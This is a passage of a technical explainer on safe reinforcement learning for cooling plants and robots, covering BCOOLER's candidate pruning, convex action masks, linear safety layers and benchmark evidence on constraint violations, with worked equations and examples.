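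In 95% of steps, BCOOLER picks the remaining candidate with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty where the networks' predictions differ. In the other 5%, about 14 steps a day, it explores by drawing at random from the remaining candidates, favouring those that might save energy but for which the predictions differ. This is safer than ε-greedy exploration on an unprotected plant because every exploratory action has passed the same checks as any other action. BCOOLER retrains the networks each day on the new data.

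The rule-based program takes over automatically if no candidate passes or if BCOOLER breaks a constraint by more than a tolerable amount. Staff can also switch BCOOLER off at any time. The building's management system runs its own safety checks and can change a setting before passing it to the equipment. Handing over control after a large violation limits the damage, but it is too late for learning that must never violate a constraint.

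### What the uncertainty margin misses

A margin of one standard deviation is fairly small. If prediction errors followed a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a candidate that only just passed the test would exceed its limit about 16% of the time. Most candidates are probably further from the limit, but an agent that saves energy by letting the water or air get warmer will tend to choose ones near it.

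The margin also depends on the networks' predictions differing when they are wrong. All ten networks learn from the same data, so they can all make the same mistake. Luo and colleagues found that their early models often ignored the settings completely, because the rule-based program had used many of the same settings throughout its logs and the networks could predict the readings well from the sensor values alone. A network that ignores the settings makes the same prediction for all 100,000 candidates. The check then passes every candidate or none, and close agreement among the networks would make it look reliable.

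Ordinary test error didn't reveal this problem because the test data contained the same fixed settings. The team instead wrote tests based on engineering knowledge, such as changing the number of running chillers in a recorded situation and checking whether the predicted energy use moved in the right direction. They eventually used a few dozen such tests to decide whether to deploy a new model. They also gave each group of predictions only the inputs it was likely to need, which made the networks use the settings more.

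Some relationships were still missing, so the team trained only on data that BCOOLER had collected while running the plant and discarded about ten times as much data from the rule-based program. This helps once the agent has been running for a while, but on its first day the only available logs are from the rule-based program, and the networks learned to ignore the settings when trained on those.

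The 15-minute predictions also miss dangers that take longer to develop. The plant's constraints allowed a chiller to switch on and off at most once every two hours, so before turning one off, the controller had to know whether the others could provide enough cooling for the next two hours. The team chose the number of running chillers using rules based on engineering knowledge and past data instead of the learned model.

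### Why the team avoided a policy network

An algorithm such as DDPG would have trained a policy network to output the 12 settings directly, with no search. Luo and colleagues decided against this because it's hard to build a network whose outputs satisfy so many constraints at once, and training one would have required carefully balancing rewards and penalties. Some of the limits were also complicated. One temperature limit was calculated from six other quantities using several minimums and maximums, with some of the quantities measured and others adjustable by the facility manager.

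A search also makes limits easier to change. BCOOLER's networks predict the temperature, not whether it will exceed a limit, so a new limit can apply at the next step without retraining. The team needed this flexibility because facility managers could easily recognise a violation but had never had to list every constraint in advance as a formula. Sometimes the constraints on the settings contradicted each other and left no permitted action. In other cases the rule-based program took actions that BCOOLER's constraints prohibited, and the team worked with Trane to relax those constraints.

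Luo and colleagues could guarantee that BCOOLER never recommends an action that breaks one of the 59 constraints on the settings. They considered it impossible to guarantee the 24 constraints on outcomes, which hold only if the predictions are correct. The building managers permitted a small amount of violation.

### Savings and violations

To measure the savings, the team alternated control each day between BCOOLER and the rule-based program. They ignored the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and building load. Each test lasted three months. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

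This is a good test of energy use, because both controllers faced similar conditions and the team had tuned the rule-based program beforehand. The savings were larger in cool weather and at low load. In hot weather at high load, the equipment was near maximum capacity, so the agent had fewer choices. The design is less suited to finding slow problems, because the controllers switched every day and the rule-based program could have corrected a gradual drift before it became a violation.

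The evidence on constraints is weaker. Luo and colleagues chart how often each outcome constraint held in one of the two experiments. They report that BCOOLER satisfied the constraints most of the time, at a rate comparable to the rule-based program's, but give no overall percentage in the text. They overstate this result in the introduction, where they describe the savings as achieved "while satisfying system constraints". Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them, and the team later corrected those limits with Trane.

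The learning wasn't free of violations, but the results suggest that the agent could save energy without breaking the limits much more often than the controller it replaced did. That could be good enough for a shopping centre, where a violation may mean a slightly warm shop. An operator whose servers must never exceed 27 °C would need to know how many violations there were and how large they were.

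The limits applied to sensor readings, which could be wrong. In one case, a chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the sensor in the shared supply pipe. The supply water had a limit of 45 °F, measured in the pipe, and BCOOLER learned that it could set the chiller to 47 °F and still meet it. Luo and colleagues present this as an improvement, which it is if the pipe sensor was correct. If the chiller's sensor was correct instead, the water was 2 °F too warm even though the pipe reading met the limit.

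### Is Google's data-centre system reinforcement learning?

BCOOLER grew out of earlier work on data centres. In *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control*, Gasparik, Gamble and Gao (2018) announced that an AI system was directly controlling the cooling of Google's data centres. Previously, people had carried out the system's recommendations. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) called the technique reinforcement learning.

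In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (March 2026), Pranjal Rawat accepts the two commercial buildings as field evidence for reinforcement learning but doesn't count Google's data centres as confirmed. He would need a public primary source showing that the controller used reinforcement learning rather than predictive control, which uses a model to plan actions over a short period. Luo and colleagues provide at least part of that evidence. They write that BCOOLER's core reinforcement learning algorithm is similar to the one that controls cooling in Google's data centres, citing the 2018 announcement. Many of them worked at Google or DeepMind, so they were in a position to know, but their one sentence about a similar algorithm doesn't give outsiders enough detail to check the claim about the data centres.

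The label "reinforcement learning" is also used loosely. The Google server-floor controller of Lazic and colleagues used model-predictive control, and *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) classifies it that way. But *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) describes model-predictive control of a large commercial data centre as an application of reinforcement learning. BCOOLER is close to the border between the two, since it searches for the action with the best predicted result over the next 15 minutes. The label makes little difference to safety here, because under either name the temperature stays within its limit only if the predictions are good enough.

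### Temperature limits in recent data-centre work

The clearest recent deployment in a data centre doesn't prune at all. Zhan and colleagues, whose agent controls fan speeds and valve openings in a production server room, put the temperature limit into the reward. For every sensor in the cold aisles, which carry cool air to the servers, they subtract

β ln(1 + exp(T − ρ)),

where T is the temperature, ρ is the safety threshold and β sets the weight of the penalty. With β = 1, the penalty is 0.05 at three degrees below the threshold, 0.69 at the threshold and 3.05 at three degrees above. The agent therefore has a reason to keep some distance from the limit. On the advice of site engineers, the reward includes a similar penalty for warm air leaving each cooling unit, which could give an earlier sign of trouble than the temperature in the aisle.

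Like any penalty, this one leaves unsafe actions available. The agent learns the penalty offline from old logs, so it doesn't have to overheat the production room, but what it learns depends on what those logs cover.

Zhan and colleagues report energy savings of 14 to 21% and no violation of any safety or operational constraint in 2,000 hours of experiments in a real data centre. That is a better safety record than Luo and colleagues claim, but 2,000 hours is only about 83 days, and the total combines short and long experiments. The team compared their method with others on a small testbed with 22 servers and one cooling unit, because violations are unacceptable in a production data centre. The production results show that the agent stayed within its limits under the conditions it met, but nothing in the method would have stopped it from choosing an unsafe action.

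Another approach is to give the agent less control. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) keeps the permitted range of temperature and humidity fixed and uses reinforcement learning to choose the airflow. The agent can't save energy by widening the permitted range, though too little airflow could still let some servers get too hot.

Benchmarks often allow violations by design. *LC-Opt* (2025), a simulated benchmark for liquid-cooled data centres, measures the percentage of time that groups of servers spend between 20 and 40 °C. This is useful for comparing controllers, but a score of 99% still means more than 14 minutes a day outside the range.

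Production evidence is scarce. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* gives an overview of reinforcement learning for cooling, and the only work it describes as deployed in a production data centre is by Zhan and colleagues. Energy figures are also hard to compare. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported double-digit savings may give operators little indication of what they could save at their own facilities. Temperature records should be treated with the same caution, because a room with plenty of spare cooling is much easier to keep safe.

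### Mapping the policy into a safe set

If engineers can describe all the safe actions as one shape, the agent doesn't have to search among candidates. Stolz and colleagues developed three masks that turn an ordinary policy's output into an action inside such a shape. All three require the shape to be convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, as an interval or a solid ball does.

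The ray mask draws a line from the centre c of the safe set through the proposed action a, and moves the action along that line towards the centre. The new action is

a′ = c + (d_safe / d_all)(a − c),

where d_safe is the distance from c to the edge of the safe set in that direction, and d_all is the distance to the edge of the full action space. An action at the edge of the full space moves to the edge of the safe set, and actions closer to the centre move by less. The program needs to be able to find the centre of the set and its edge in any direction.

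The generator mask needs a more specific kind of shape, called a zonotope. It consists of every point that can be reached by starting at a centre and adding a multiple between −1 and 1 of each of several fixed vectors, the generators. The policy chooses only the multiples, β, and the mask calculates

a′ = c + Gβ,

where the columns of the matrix G are the generators.

The two fans from the earlier example show why this helps when settings depend on each other. Their speeds had to add up to between 105 and 115%, and a coarse grid missed every safe pair. Take a centre of (55, 55) and two generators, (2.5, 2.5) and (40, −40). The first changes both speeds together, and the second raises one while lowering the other. If the policy outputs 0.4 and −0.5, the fan speeds are

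55 + 0.4 × 2.5 − 0.5 × 40 = 36% and 55 + 0.4 × 2.5 + 0.5 × 40 = 76%.

The two values add up to 112%, so the pair is safe. The sum is always 110 plus five times the first output, so every output between −1 and 1 gives a safe pair. A policy that draws from a bell curve sometimes produces a number outside this range, which the program has to clip before applying the mask.

The distributional mask, the rescaled policy density from the previous section, is closest to pruning a finite list. It can work with any convex set that the program can sample.

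### A worked example on an interval

For a single number, the generator mask is a simple linear map. Suppose that the cart's force can range from −1 newton, which is full braking, to 1 newton towards the wall. In the present state, only forces from −1 to 0.2 are safe. The safe interval has its centre at −0.4 and extends 0.6 in each direction, so a proposed force of 0.5 becomes

−0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = −0.1.

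The ray mask gives a different answer. From the centre at −0.4, the edge of the safe interval is 0.6 away in the direction of the wall, and the edge of the full interval is 1.4 away. The proposed force of 0.5 becomes

−0.4 + (0.6 / 1.4) × 0.9 ≈ −0.01.

| Proposed force | Linear map (generator mask) | Ray mask |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −0.7 | −0.82 | −0.7 |
| 0.1 | −0.34 | −0.19 |
| 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.01 |
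| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Stolz and colleagues write that the two masks are mathematically equivalent when the safe set is an interval. The formulas as printed are equivalent if the safe interval and the full interval have the same centre, but they are not equivalent in this example. Both masks produce safe actions here, so the difference affects only how the agent learns and behaves.

Both masks also change actions that were already safe. A push of 0.1 newtons was allowed, but each mask turns it into braking. The agent can still push with 0.2 newtons by proposing 1, so it loses no safe action, but it has to learn that the same output produces different forces in different states. The distributional mask draws only from the part of the policy's distribution below 0.2 and keeps the relative preferences within that part, as pruning a list does, so it doesn't move safe actions.

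The ray mask has an advantage during learning. It stretches or compresses the policy's distribution, but the amount depends only on the two shapes and not on the policy's parameters. The gradient that a policy-gradient algorithm needs is therefore the same as for the original policy:

∇ log π_m(a′ | s) = ∇ log π(a | s).

The ray and generator masks avoid the integral that makes the distributional mask difficult to use. An engineer can place the ray mask between an existing policy-gradient algorithm and the plant without changing the update. The generator mask can be added the same way if there are as many generators as action dimensions and G can be inverted. With more generators, several outputs can produce the same action, so the algorithm needs a different gradient formula, which Stolz and colleagues derive for policies that follow a normal distribution.

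### How the masks performed

Stolz and colleagues tested the masks with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common policy-gradient algorithm, on four simulated tasks with ten training runs each. They also tested a simple alternative that replaces any action outside the set with a random action from inside it.

The masks clearly helped in a navigation task, in which a point had to reach a goal without hitting a circular obstacle. Reaching the goal earned 100 points, a collision lost 100, and each step carried a small penalty. After training, ordinary PPO averaged −71 and random replacement −60. The ray mask averaged −20, the distributional mask −14 and the generator mask 19.

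On two quadrotor tasks, the masks learned faster than ordinary PPO, but random replacement reached about the same final return. Someone who already has the safe set may therefore gain little reward from a mask on such tasks. From the first three tasks, Stolz and colleagues suggest that masks outperform replacement when the safe set isn't too small a part of the action space. The set's size can't be the whole explanation, because on the fourth task, a walking robot with a power limit, the permitted set filled only about 8% of the action space, yet the ray mask averaged 1,942 and the generator mask 1,444, compared with 235 for replacement.

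Describing the set of permitted actions more exactly can make learning harder. For the walking robot, Stolz and colleagues approximated the permitted ball with a zonotope of 36 generators, so the policy had to choose 36 numbers to control six motors. They think this is why the generator mask did worse than the ray mask. In early trials with 12 generators, the generator mask did better than the ray mask, even though the zonotope excluded more of the permitted actions.

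PPO without any power limit averaged a return of 2,178 on the same robot, but only 0.05% of its actions would have met the limit. The ray mask reached about 89% of that return while keeping every action within the limit. Results varied a lot between runs, so the exact percentage means little, but the constraint clearly didn't prevent the robot from learning to walk.

### Where the safe set comes from

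The power limit was easy to describe because it applies directly to the action and never changes. In the other three tasks, the safe set depended on the state, and the program had to recalculate it at every step.

For the quadrotors, Stolz and colleagues started with a control-invariant set of states. At each step, an optimiser set the zonotope's centre and the length of each generator to make the zonotope as large as possible. Every action in it had to return the quadrotor to the control-invariant set by the next step, under every disturbance in the model, and keep it within its limits on the way. These requirements rule out actions that would be unsafe between readings or lead to danger after the next one, which checking only the next reading would miss.

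The calculation used a linear approximation of the quadrotor's motion, with a margin for its errors. One of the quadrotors had 12 state variables and four action dimensions, so the method isn't limited to the smallest examples, although that quadrotor's equations were already linear.

Most of the extra computing time went into finding the safe set. In the navigation task, training took about three minutes with ordinary PPO, 42 minutes with the generator mask and 52 with the ray mask. For the quadrotors, the two masks took 2.5 to 4 times as long as ordinary PPO. A real cooling plant has minutes to choose each action, so the delay might be acceptable if the calculation remained practical with many more variables.

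Requiring a convex set can also exclude useful actions. The safe area around an obstacle isn't convex, because a straight line between two safe points may pass through the obstacle. In the navigation task, the program therefore drew a line touching the obstacle and kept the point on the side it was already on for the next step. The fan that vibrates dangerously between 85 and 90% causes a similar problem, because any interval that contains the safe speeds on both sides of that range also contains the dangerous ones. The controller has to choose one safe range or switch between two masks.

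Whole-number settings don't fit into a convex set either, so five of the 12 settings in the chiller plant would need a separate method. Sampling can handle both gaps and whole numbers because it checks each complete action individually.

The masks guarantee safety only if the set contains no unsafe action. Calculating such a set for the chiller plant would require a physical model that links the 12 settings to the 24 constrained readings, with reliable bounds on the model's errors. Luo and colleagues chose reinforcement learning partly to avoid creating and maintaining a detailed physical model for every building.

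## Correcting the action with a learned linear model

Action correction repairs the one action that the policy proposes, so the controller doesn't need 100,000 candidates or a complete description of the safe set. The controller predicts how each safety signal will respond to the action. If a prediction exceeds its limit, the controller changes the action just enough to bring the prediction back within the limit. The safety layer of Dalal and colleagues does this with a model learned from data and a formula that takes three lines of code.

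### Constraints built by hand

*OptLayer* (Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana, 2017) had already corrected the actions of a six-joint industrial robot arm. A neural network proposed a change in each joint angle, and a solver then found the nearest action that satisfied a list of linear constraints. This problem is called a quadratic program because the quantity to minimise, the squared distance from the proposal, is quadratic. The team wrote 36 constraints on the joints and 20 on collisions, using the robot's specifications and geometric models of its parts.

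The collision constraints limit how fast the arm may approach an obstacle, and the limit shrinks as the arm gets closer. Suppose the arm may approach at 0.4 metres per second from 10 cm away and not at all from 2 cm. At 6 cm, halfway between, it may approach at 0.2 metres per second.

In 7,000 simulated episodes, the arm never collided when it carried out corrected actions, while an arm trained the ordinary way didn't learn to avoid collisions effectively. The correction added about 4 milliseconds per step. Pham and colleagues then trained a real arm for six hours on a simpler task, reaching a fixed target without touching a cake, and it never hit the cake. This is valuable evidence because the arm learned on real hardware, but the method depends on knowing the arm's shape and the obstacle's position. An engineer can't get similar knowledge of how a busy server room responds to a valve from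 a specification sheet.

### A model that is linear in the action

Dalal and colleagues learn each constraint from recorded steps. For safety signal i, their model is

c̄ᵢ(s′) ≈ c̄ᵢ(s) + gᵢ(s)ᵀa.

The model predicts the next reading by adding the effect of the action to the present reading. That effect, gᵢ(s)ᵀa, is found by multiplying each entry of the vector gᵢ(s) by the matching entry of the action a and adding the results. A small neural network calculates gᵢ(s) from the state, so the effect of a valve can depend on the water temperature. In any one state, though, doubling the action doubles the predicted change.

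Training adjusts the network to minimise the squared prediction errors,

Σ [ c̄ᵢ(s′) − c̄ᵢ(s) − gᵢ(s)ᵀa ]²,

summed over recorded transitions (s, a, s′). Because the model predicts only one step, the engineers don't need to know the behaviour policy that chose the actions. A network with a single layer of 10 hidden neurons was enough for every task in the paper. The team trained it once, before the agent started learning, and found no benefit from continuing to train it afterwards.

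### The smallest correction

If the policy proposes the action μ(s), the safety layer looks for the action a that will

minimise ½‖a − μ(s)‖² subject to c̄ᵢ(s) + gᵢ(s)ᵀa ≤ Cᵢ for every i.

With one constraint, a few lines of algebra give the answer. Leaving out the subscripts and the state, the Lagrangian combines the distance and the constraint in one expression:

L = ½‖a − μ‖² + λ(c̄ + gᵀa − C), with λ ≥ 0.

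At the best action, the slope of L with respect to a is zero, so a − μ + λg = 0, or

a = μ − λg.

The correction therefore moves the action directly against g, the direction in which the signal rises fastest. A second condition requires λ(c̄ + gᵀa − C) = 0. If λ is positive, the corrected action must put the prediction exactly on the limit. Substituting the formula for a gives

λ = (c̄ + gᵀμ − C) / gᵀg.

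The numerator is the amount by which the proposed action would exceed the limit, according to the model. If it is negative, the proposed action is already safe, and the program sets λ to zero. Because the problem is convex, an action that meets these conditions is the best one overall.

Take the server room at 26.8 °C with a limit of 27 °C. Let the two numbers in the action measure how far below a reference setting the fan and the valve operate, so that larger numbers mean less cooling. The network outputs g = (0.6, 0.8), and the policy proposes (0.5, 0.5) to save energy. The predicted temperature is

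26.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 27.5 °C,

which is 0.5 °C too warm. Since gᵀg = 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, the multiplier λ is 0.5, and the corrected action is

(0.5, 0.5) − 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.2, 0.1).

The new prediction is 26.8 + 0.12 + 0.08 = 27 °C.

The layer changes the valve more than the fan because the temperature is more sensitive to the valve. It doesn't account for how much energy each change uses, so another safe action might use less. Every correction also brings the predicted temperature exactly to the limit the engineer set, so that limit has to include a safety margin.

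### What to record after a correction

A proposal of (0.8, 0.9) would raise the predicted temperature to 28 °C, and the layer would also correct it to (0.2, 0.1). The agent then observes the same temperature and energy use after either proposal, so its experience doesn't show that one was more dangerous.

Pham and colleagues compared three ways of learning from corrected actions. In the first, the agent recorded its proposed action and the result, as if the correction were part of the environment. It learned about as well as an unprotected agent, reaching an average reward of 700 after 4,950 episodes, compared with 5,350 for the unprotected one. In the second, the agent recorded the corrected action and never learned to reach the target, probably because the corrected actions were too far from anything the policy would have chosen. In the third, the agent learned from both the proposed and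 corrected actions, with a penalty proportional to how far its proposal broke the constraints, and reached the same reward after 3,250 episodes.

In the third version, the program calculates the penalty from the proposed action, so the penalty works without any collision. The trained policy should then need fewer corrections. Dalal and colleagues saw corrections decline without a penalty. In a video of one task, their agent gradually learned the manoeuvres that the layer had been making for it.

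### Four simulated tasks

Dalal and colleagues tested the layer with DDPG on four tasks. In two, the agent set a ball's velocity to keep it close to a moving target, on a line or in a cube. In the other two, it used thrusters to steer a spaceship to a fixed target, along a corridor or inside a diamond-shaped arena. The constraints applied to the distances from the walls, and an episode ended as soon as the ball left its region or the spaceship's bow touched a wall.

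For each task, the team first trained the model on 1,000 episodes of random actions. They also gave the layer some slack, so that it started correcting 0.1 units from the edge of the ball's 1-unit-wide region and 0.05 units from the edge of the spaceship's 1-unit-wide corridor.

In ten training runs per task, the agent with the safety layer had no violations in any of the plotted results, and it learned faster. In the spaceship tasks, it was the only agent that learned to reach the target reliably. With plain DDPG and DDPG with a penalty near the walls, many episodes ended in a violation.

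The team gave the penalty method an advantage by trying six widths for the penalty zone, from 0.08 to 0.23 units, and using the best one for each task. Even so, no width came close to zero violations. Width had no clear relationship to safety, so an engineer would have to find the best width by trial and error.

However, they tried only one size of penalty in each pair of tasks, 1 point for the ball and 1,000 for the spaceship, and the size matters a lot. Pham and colleagues varied it in a simpler task with a two-jointed arm. With a penalty of 20, the arm never learned to avoid the obstacle. With 1,000, it stayed near its starting position and ignored the targets. Penalties of 100 and 200 led to similar rewards, but 200 led to half as many collisions. In the spaceship tasks, the penalty made DDPG's returns strongly negative. A better choice might have helped there, but it probably wouldn't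 have eliminated violations.

The layer's advantage in reward is also partly due to the design of the tasks. The agent earned its 1,000 points only at the target, and hitting a wall sent the spaceship back to the start, so an agent that kept hitting walls had little chance to discover the reward. In a task that continues after a violation, the layer might not speed up learning as much.

### Violations outside the plotted counts

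Each random episode before training ended at a time limit or at a constraint violation, and the paper doesn't report how many ended with a violation. These violations do no harm in a simulator, but on a real plant the same procedure would start with 1,000 episodes of random actions and no safety layer. A claim of zero violations from the first action would have to cover those episodes.

Dalal and colleagues answer that on a real plant, a fallback controller would take over before the temperature reached the operator's limit. The end of an episode in the simulation represents this takeover. This is a reasonable way to collect data, but safety during pretraining then depends on the fallback controller. They also suggest that the layer could reduce the number of takeovers, and therefore costs. The experiments support that more modest claim better than the claim that the layer could replace the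 fallback.

The plotted violations come from evaluation episodes, run after each training episode to measure progress. The paper says that the agent never broke a constraint during training, but its plots don't include the training episodes themselves. This omission matters because DDPG explores during training by adding random noise to its actions, and the paper doesn't specify whether the noise is added before or after the correction. The layer can correct for noise added before it, but noise added afterwards may make a safe action on the edge of the limit unsafe.

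The algorithm in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces* (Sheebaelhamd, Zisis and colleagues, 2021), a later extension, adds exploration noise after the correction, which can make the action unsafe again. A safety layer should correct the final action, after all the noise has been added and just before the action goes to the equipment.

### Motion that the model leaves out

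If the action is zero, the model predicts that the safety signal won't change. This suits the ball, because an action of zero sets its velocity to zero, but not the spaceship, which keeps drifting when its thrusters are off. At the reference setting in the server room, the model predicts that the temperature will stay at 26.8 °C no matter how much heat the servers produce.

Training on random actions doesn't correct this omission. If the actions average zero in every state, as uniform random thrusts between −1 and 1 do, the best fit for g is the effect of the thrust alone, and the network can't reduce the error from the drift. For example, suppose the cart weighs 1 kilogram, acts every 0.1 seconds and is moving towards the wall at 1 metre per second. With no force, it will travel 0.1 metres by the next step, but the model predicts no movement. A force of 1 newton changes that distance by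 only 0.005 metres.

The safety layer therefore does little until the cart is almost at the limit it was given, and then outputs a very strong braking command. To gain 1 centimetre at the next step, the formula gives a correction of 2 newtons, twice what the cart's motor can produce. The layer behaves much like a controller that makes no prediction and brakes only after the cart crosses a line, so it needs about as much slack.

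Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that one step isn't enough for every system, but argue that cooling plants and robots respond fairly quickly, so "reasonable slack" makes the constraints achievable despite inertia. Their results support this for a spaceship with a slack of 0.05 units. But they chose the slack by hand and don't report the top speed or braking distance, so the experiment doesn't help an engineer work out the right slack for another system.

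The missing drift is easy to add. A second output of the network, h(s), could predict how the signal changes when the action is zero:

c̄(s′) ≈ c̄(s) + h(s) + g(s)ᵀa.

The correction then uses the same formula with h added to the predicted excess. This would detect that a busy room is already warming, but a one-step prediction could still come too late for a fast-moving cart.

### Better predictions with a worse correction

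Dalal and colleagues found that a more accurate model didn't necessarily make a better safety layer. When they repeated one random action throughout each pretraining episode, instead of drawing a new one at every step, the model's predictions became more accurate but the layer performed worse. They conclude that varied exploration in the data matters more than low prediction error.

Inertia offers a likely explanation. Suppose that the cart starts at rest and a constant force of a newtons pushes it for one second. It is then moving at a metres per second, and in the next 0.1 seconds it travels

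0.1a + 0.005a = 0.105a metres.

Only 0.005a comes from the force during that step. But in these data the speed is always proportional to the force, so the network can predict the movement perfectly by attributing all of it to the force. Its g is then 21 times too large. The layer divides by g to calculate the change in force, so its correction is 21 times too small.

Logs from a working plant can cause the same error. Suppose the old controller always chose (0.5, 0.5) in the state from the earlier example, where the true effects are (0.6, 0.8). The temperature rose by 0.7 °C each time. A model with g = (1.4, 0) predicts this rise just as well, because 1.4 × 0.5 is also 0.7, but with this g the whole rise comes from the fan. For a limit of 27 °C, the layer would change the action to about (0.14, 0.5), and the room would actually reach about 27.3 °C.

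Dalal and colleagues motivate their method with existing logs from controllers that nobody can describe mathematically. Such logs have the right format, but every experiment in the paper used purely random actions, and the paper leaves data typical of real plants to future work. This is a serious gap in the argument for using existing logs. An engineer with years of logs would still need some random exploration within safe limits, like that of Lazic and colleagues, and tests that change one setting at a time, like those of Luo and colleagues.

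### One constraint at a time

With several constraints, the safety layer calculates λ for each one and corrects the action only for the constraint with the largest λ. This gives the right answer if no more than one constraint affects the result.

Suppose two action values have separate limits, a₁ ≤ 0.2 and a₂ ≤ 0.5, and the policy proposes (1, 1). The multiplier is 0.8 for the first limit and 0.5 for the second. The layer corrects only for the first and returns (0.2, 1), which still exceeds the second limit. The nearest safe action is (0.2, 0.5).

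Dalal and colleagues justify the shortcut by saying that an object moving among obstacles usually has only one closest obstacle. They report no problems in corners. Where constraints overlap, they suggest combining them into a single safety signal, such as the smaller of the distances to two walls. They got similar results when they tried this in the simplest task, the ball on a line. They say combining more than a few signals needs further study. A cooling plant is a harder case because temperature and pressure can both be close to their limits in normal operation.

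The quadratic program also leaves out the limits of the equipment. In the server room example at 26.8 °C, with g = (0.6, 0.8), the fan's number can't go below zero if its reference setting is already full speed. The policy proposes (0.1, 0.9), and the formula corrects this to about (−0.25, 0.44), which would require more than full fan speed. If the layer then replaces −0.25 with zero, the predicted temperature is about 27.15 °C. The action (0, 0.25) would have kept the predicted temperature at 27 °C, but the layer misses it because it applies the fan's limit only after correcting for temperature. To find that action, the quadratic program has to include the fan's limit as another constraint, and both constraints are then active at once.

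### Tests by other researchers

Two later benchmarks tested the safety layer on harder tasks, and it left many violations in both. In *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) combined the layer with TD3, a successor to DDPG, and ran each of six tasks five times. The table gives the percentage of steps with a violation, first for the trained policy and then over all of training.

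| Task | Trained policy: TD3 alone | Trained policy: with layer | Training: TD3 alone | Training: with layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot with a speed limit | 95.3 | 12.7 | 62.6 | 8.0 |
| Cart balancing a pole | 12.9 | 7.0 | 20.0 | 18.3 |
| Quadrotor following a path | 48.4 | 18.8 | 42.2 | 39.4 |
| Point avoiding hazards | 5.4 | 5.2 | 12.8 | 5.8 |
| Arm pushing a cube | 12.6 | 6.3 | 12.4 | 12.9 |
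| Car in traffic | 3.8 | 2.6 | 6.2 | 4.0 |

The layer made a large difference for the robot with a speed limit, but during training it barely helped the quadrotor and didn't help the robot arm. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weak results to errors in the linear model and to correcting for only one step, which leaves out later risks.

However, the test put the layer at a disadvantage. Dalal and colleagues designed the layer for quantities that change smoothly, such as the distance to a wall, which shrinks before a collision. The test's safety signal was 1 when a violation occurred and 0 otherwise, so it gave no warning. Zhang and colleagues chose this signal because it requires no special design for each task. Their results are therefore a fair guide for someone who can only detect failures, but less so for someone who can measure a smoothly changing quantity such as temperature.

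They also had a competing method to promote, which trains the policy to avoid predicted risks and then makes up to 20 small corrections to each action. After training, the policy's violation rate on the speed-limit task was 0.6% with the full method and 39% with only the corrections. Corrections seem to work much better when the policy's proposed actions are already nearly safe, which is least likely at the start of learning.

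*GUARD* (2023), a benchmark with nine types of simulated robots, shows where the linear model fails. The benchmark combined the layer with TRPO, a policy-gradient algorithm. In a task where each robot had to reach a goal among eight hazards, the layer reduced the average cost per episode at the end of training from 1.68 to 0.20 for a drone and from 23.9 to 0.48 for an arm with three joints. But it raised the cost from 8.0 to 46.0 for a four-legged robot called Ant, and also raised it for a hopping robot, a walking robot and a humanoid.

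*GUARD* attributes these failures to complex motion that a linear model approximates poorly. If g has the wrong sign, the correction pushes the robot towards the hazard, so a bad safety layer can be worse than none. Even where the layer worked, it could greatly reduce the return. The three-jointed arm's return was 4.2 with the layer and 19.9 without it.

Each result is an average of two runs, so small differences mean little, but a nearly sixfold increase is hard to dismiss. Ant also did much worse with the layer in two other tasks. With the layer, average cost at the end of training was zero in only one of the 45 combinations of robot, task and hazard type, a drone defending an area. The first third of each experiment was training without the layer, to collect data for the model, so none of these runs tested safety from the first action.

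### Correcting for several constraints

Sheebaelhamd and colleagues replaced the one-constraint formula with a numerical solver that handles all the constraints together. They simulated three agents that had to reach separate targets without colliding. Each agent had to avoid the other two, which gave six constraints. In ten training runs of 8,000 episodes each, the agents never collided under normal conditions.

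The solver can't correct a proposed action if no action satisfies every constraint. To create such situations, the team either started the agents in unsafe positions or disturbed them after every step. The solver had no solution at some point in 21% of episodes with unsafe starts and 57% of those with disturbances, which left the agents without protection when they most needed it.

Their remedy was to allow violations at a high price. The softened program finds the action that will

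minimise ‖a − μ(s)‖² + ρ Σ εᵢ subject to c̄ᵢ(s) + gᵢ(s)ᵀa ≤ Cᵢ + εᵢ and εᵢ ≥ 0,

where εᵢ is the predicted amount by which the action exceeds limit i, and ρ is a large number, 1,000 in the experiments. If some action meets every limit and ρ is large enough, the answer is the same as before. If the server room is at 27.6 °C and the strongest possible cooling would bring it only to 27.3 °C, the strict program has no answer, while the soft one chooses the strongest cooling and accepts an excess of 0.3 °C.

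| Average collisions during training | No correction | Strict constraints | Soft constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe starts | 174,267 | 27,210 | 3,977 |
| Disturbances | 194,844 | 112,190 | 3,899 |

The soft version had about 98% fewer collisions than learning without correction, but still about one for every two episodes. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues say that it doesn't guarantee zero violations. They also suggest that it removes the need for a backup policy. That seems too optimistic for a plant with a hard limit, because the soft program computes only the least bad action for the next step, without computing a path back to safety.

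For a small number of constraints, a program can find the exact answer without an iterative solver. *CALOS* (2026) corrects three torques on a quadrotor subject to five linear constraints. Since at most three independent constraints can determine three numbers, the program tries every set of up to three constraints:

1 + 5 + 10 + 10 = 26 sets.

For each set, it calculates the action that lies exactly on those limits, and it keeps the nearest one that satisfies all five. The calculations can run in parallel, so the method suits thousands of simulations at once. The method doesn't scale to a large plant. The chiller plant of Luo and colleagues, with 12 settings and 24 constraints, would require about 9.7 million sets, so an ordinary solver would be a better choice.

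A better solver can't help when no safe action exists, and adding constraints makes that more likely. *Dexterous Safe Control for Humanoids in Cluttered Environments* (2025) uses a separate constraint for each pair of a robot body part and an obstacle, and notes that the resulting optimization problem can easily have no solution.

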